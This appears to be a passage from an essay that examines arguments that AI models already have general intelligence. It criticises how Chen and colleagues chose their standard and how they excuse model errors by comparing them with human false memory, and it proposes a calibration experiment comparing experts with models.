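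Chen and colleagues take the opposite side. They published their standard of conversation and expert work, which Johnson describes, only in 2026, when they thought the leading models already met it. Enthusiasts, like sceptics, can choose a standard to suit their view, in their case by setting it just below what machines have already achieved. In Chen and colleagues' favour, Turing proposed conversation as a test in 1950, and people used olympiads to identify talented students long before anyone tried them on machines.

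They do better on the second condition, because their whole argument is that we should judge machines as we judge people. According to Daily Nous, they say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. But they also use this comparison to excuse failures. When a model confidently states something false, they answer that people have false memories too. Since people make almost every kind of mistake, this answer could excuse nearly any failure.

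A commenter at Daily Nous suggests a way to test whether the comparison with human memory excuses a model's errors. If we asked a philosophy professor specific questions, she could say roughly where her answers might be wrong, and we could compare this with her actual errors. The commenter thinks a model's errors would be completely unpredictable, but offers no measurements. Researchers could give experts and models the same new questions and collect a confidence rating for each answer. If an expert was right on 90% of her answers rated 90% certain, and a model on only 60% of its answers with that rating, the comparison would be a poor excuse for the model's errors.

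Chen and colleagues would have to say before the experiment how large a gap they would count against general intelligence. Other enthusiasts should make a similar commitment. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* claims that models have already achieved generality, and predicts that "decades from now" people will recognise them as the first true examples of artificial general intelligence. Nobody can check that prediction for a long time, and even then we would learn what people had come to call the models. Turing's prediction raised the same question of labels.
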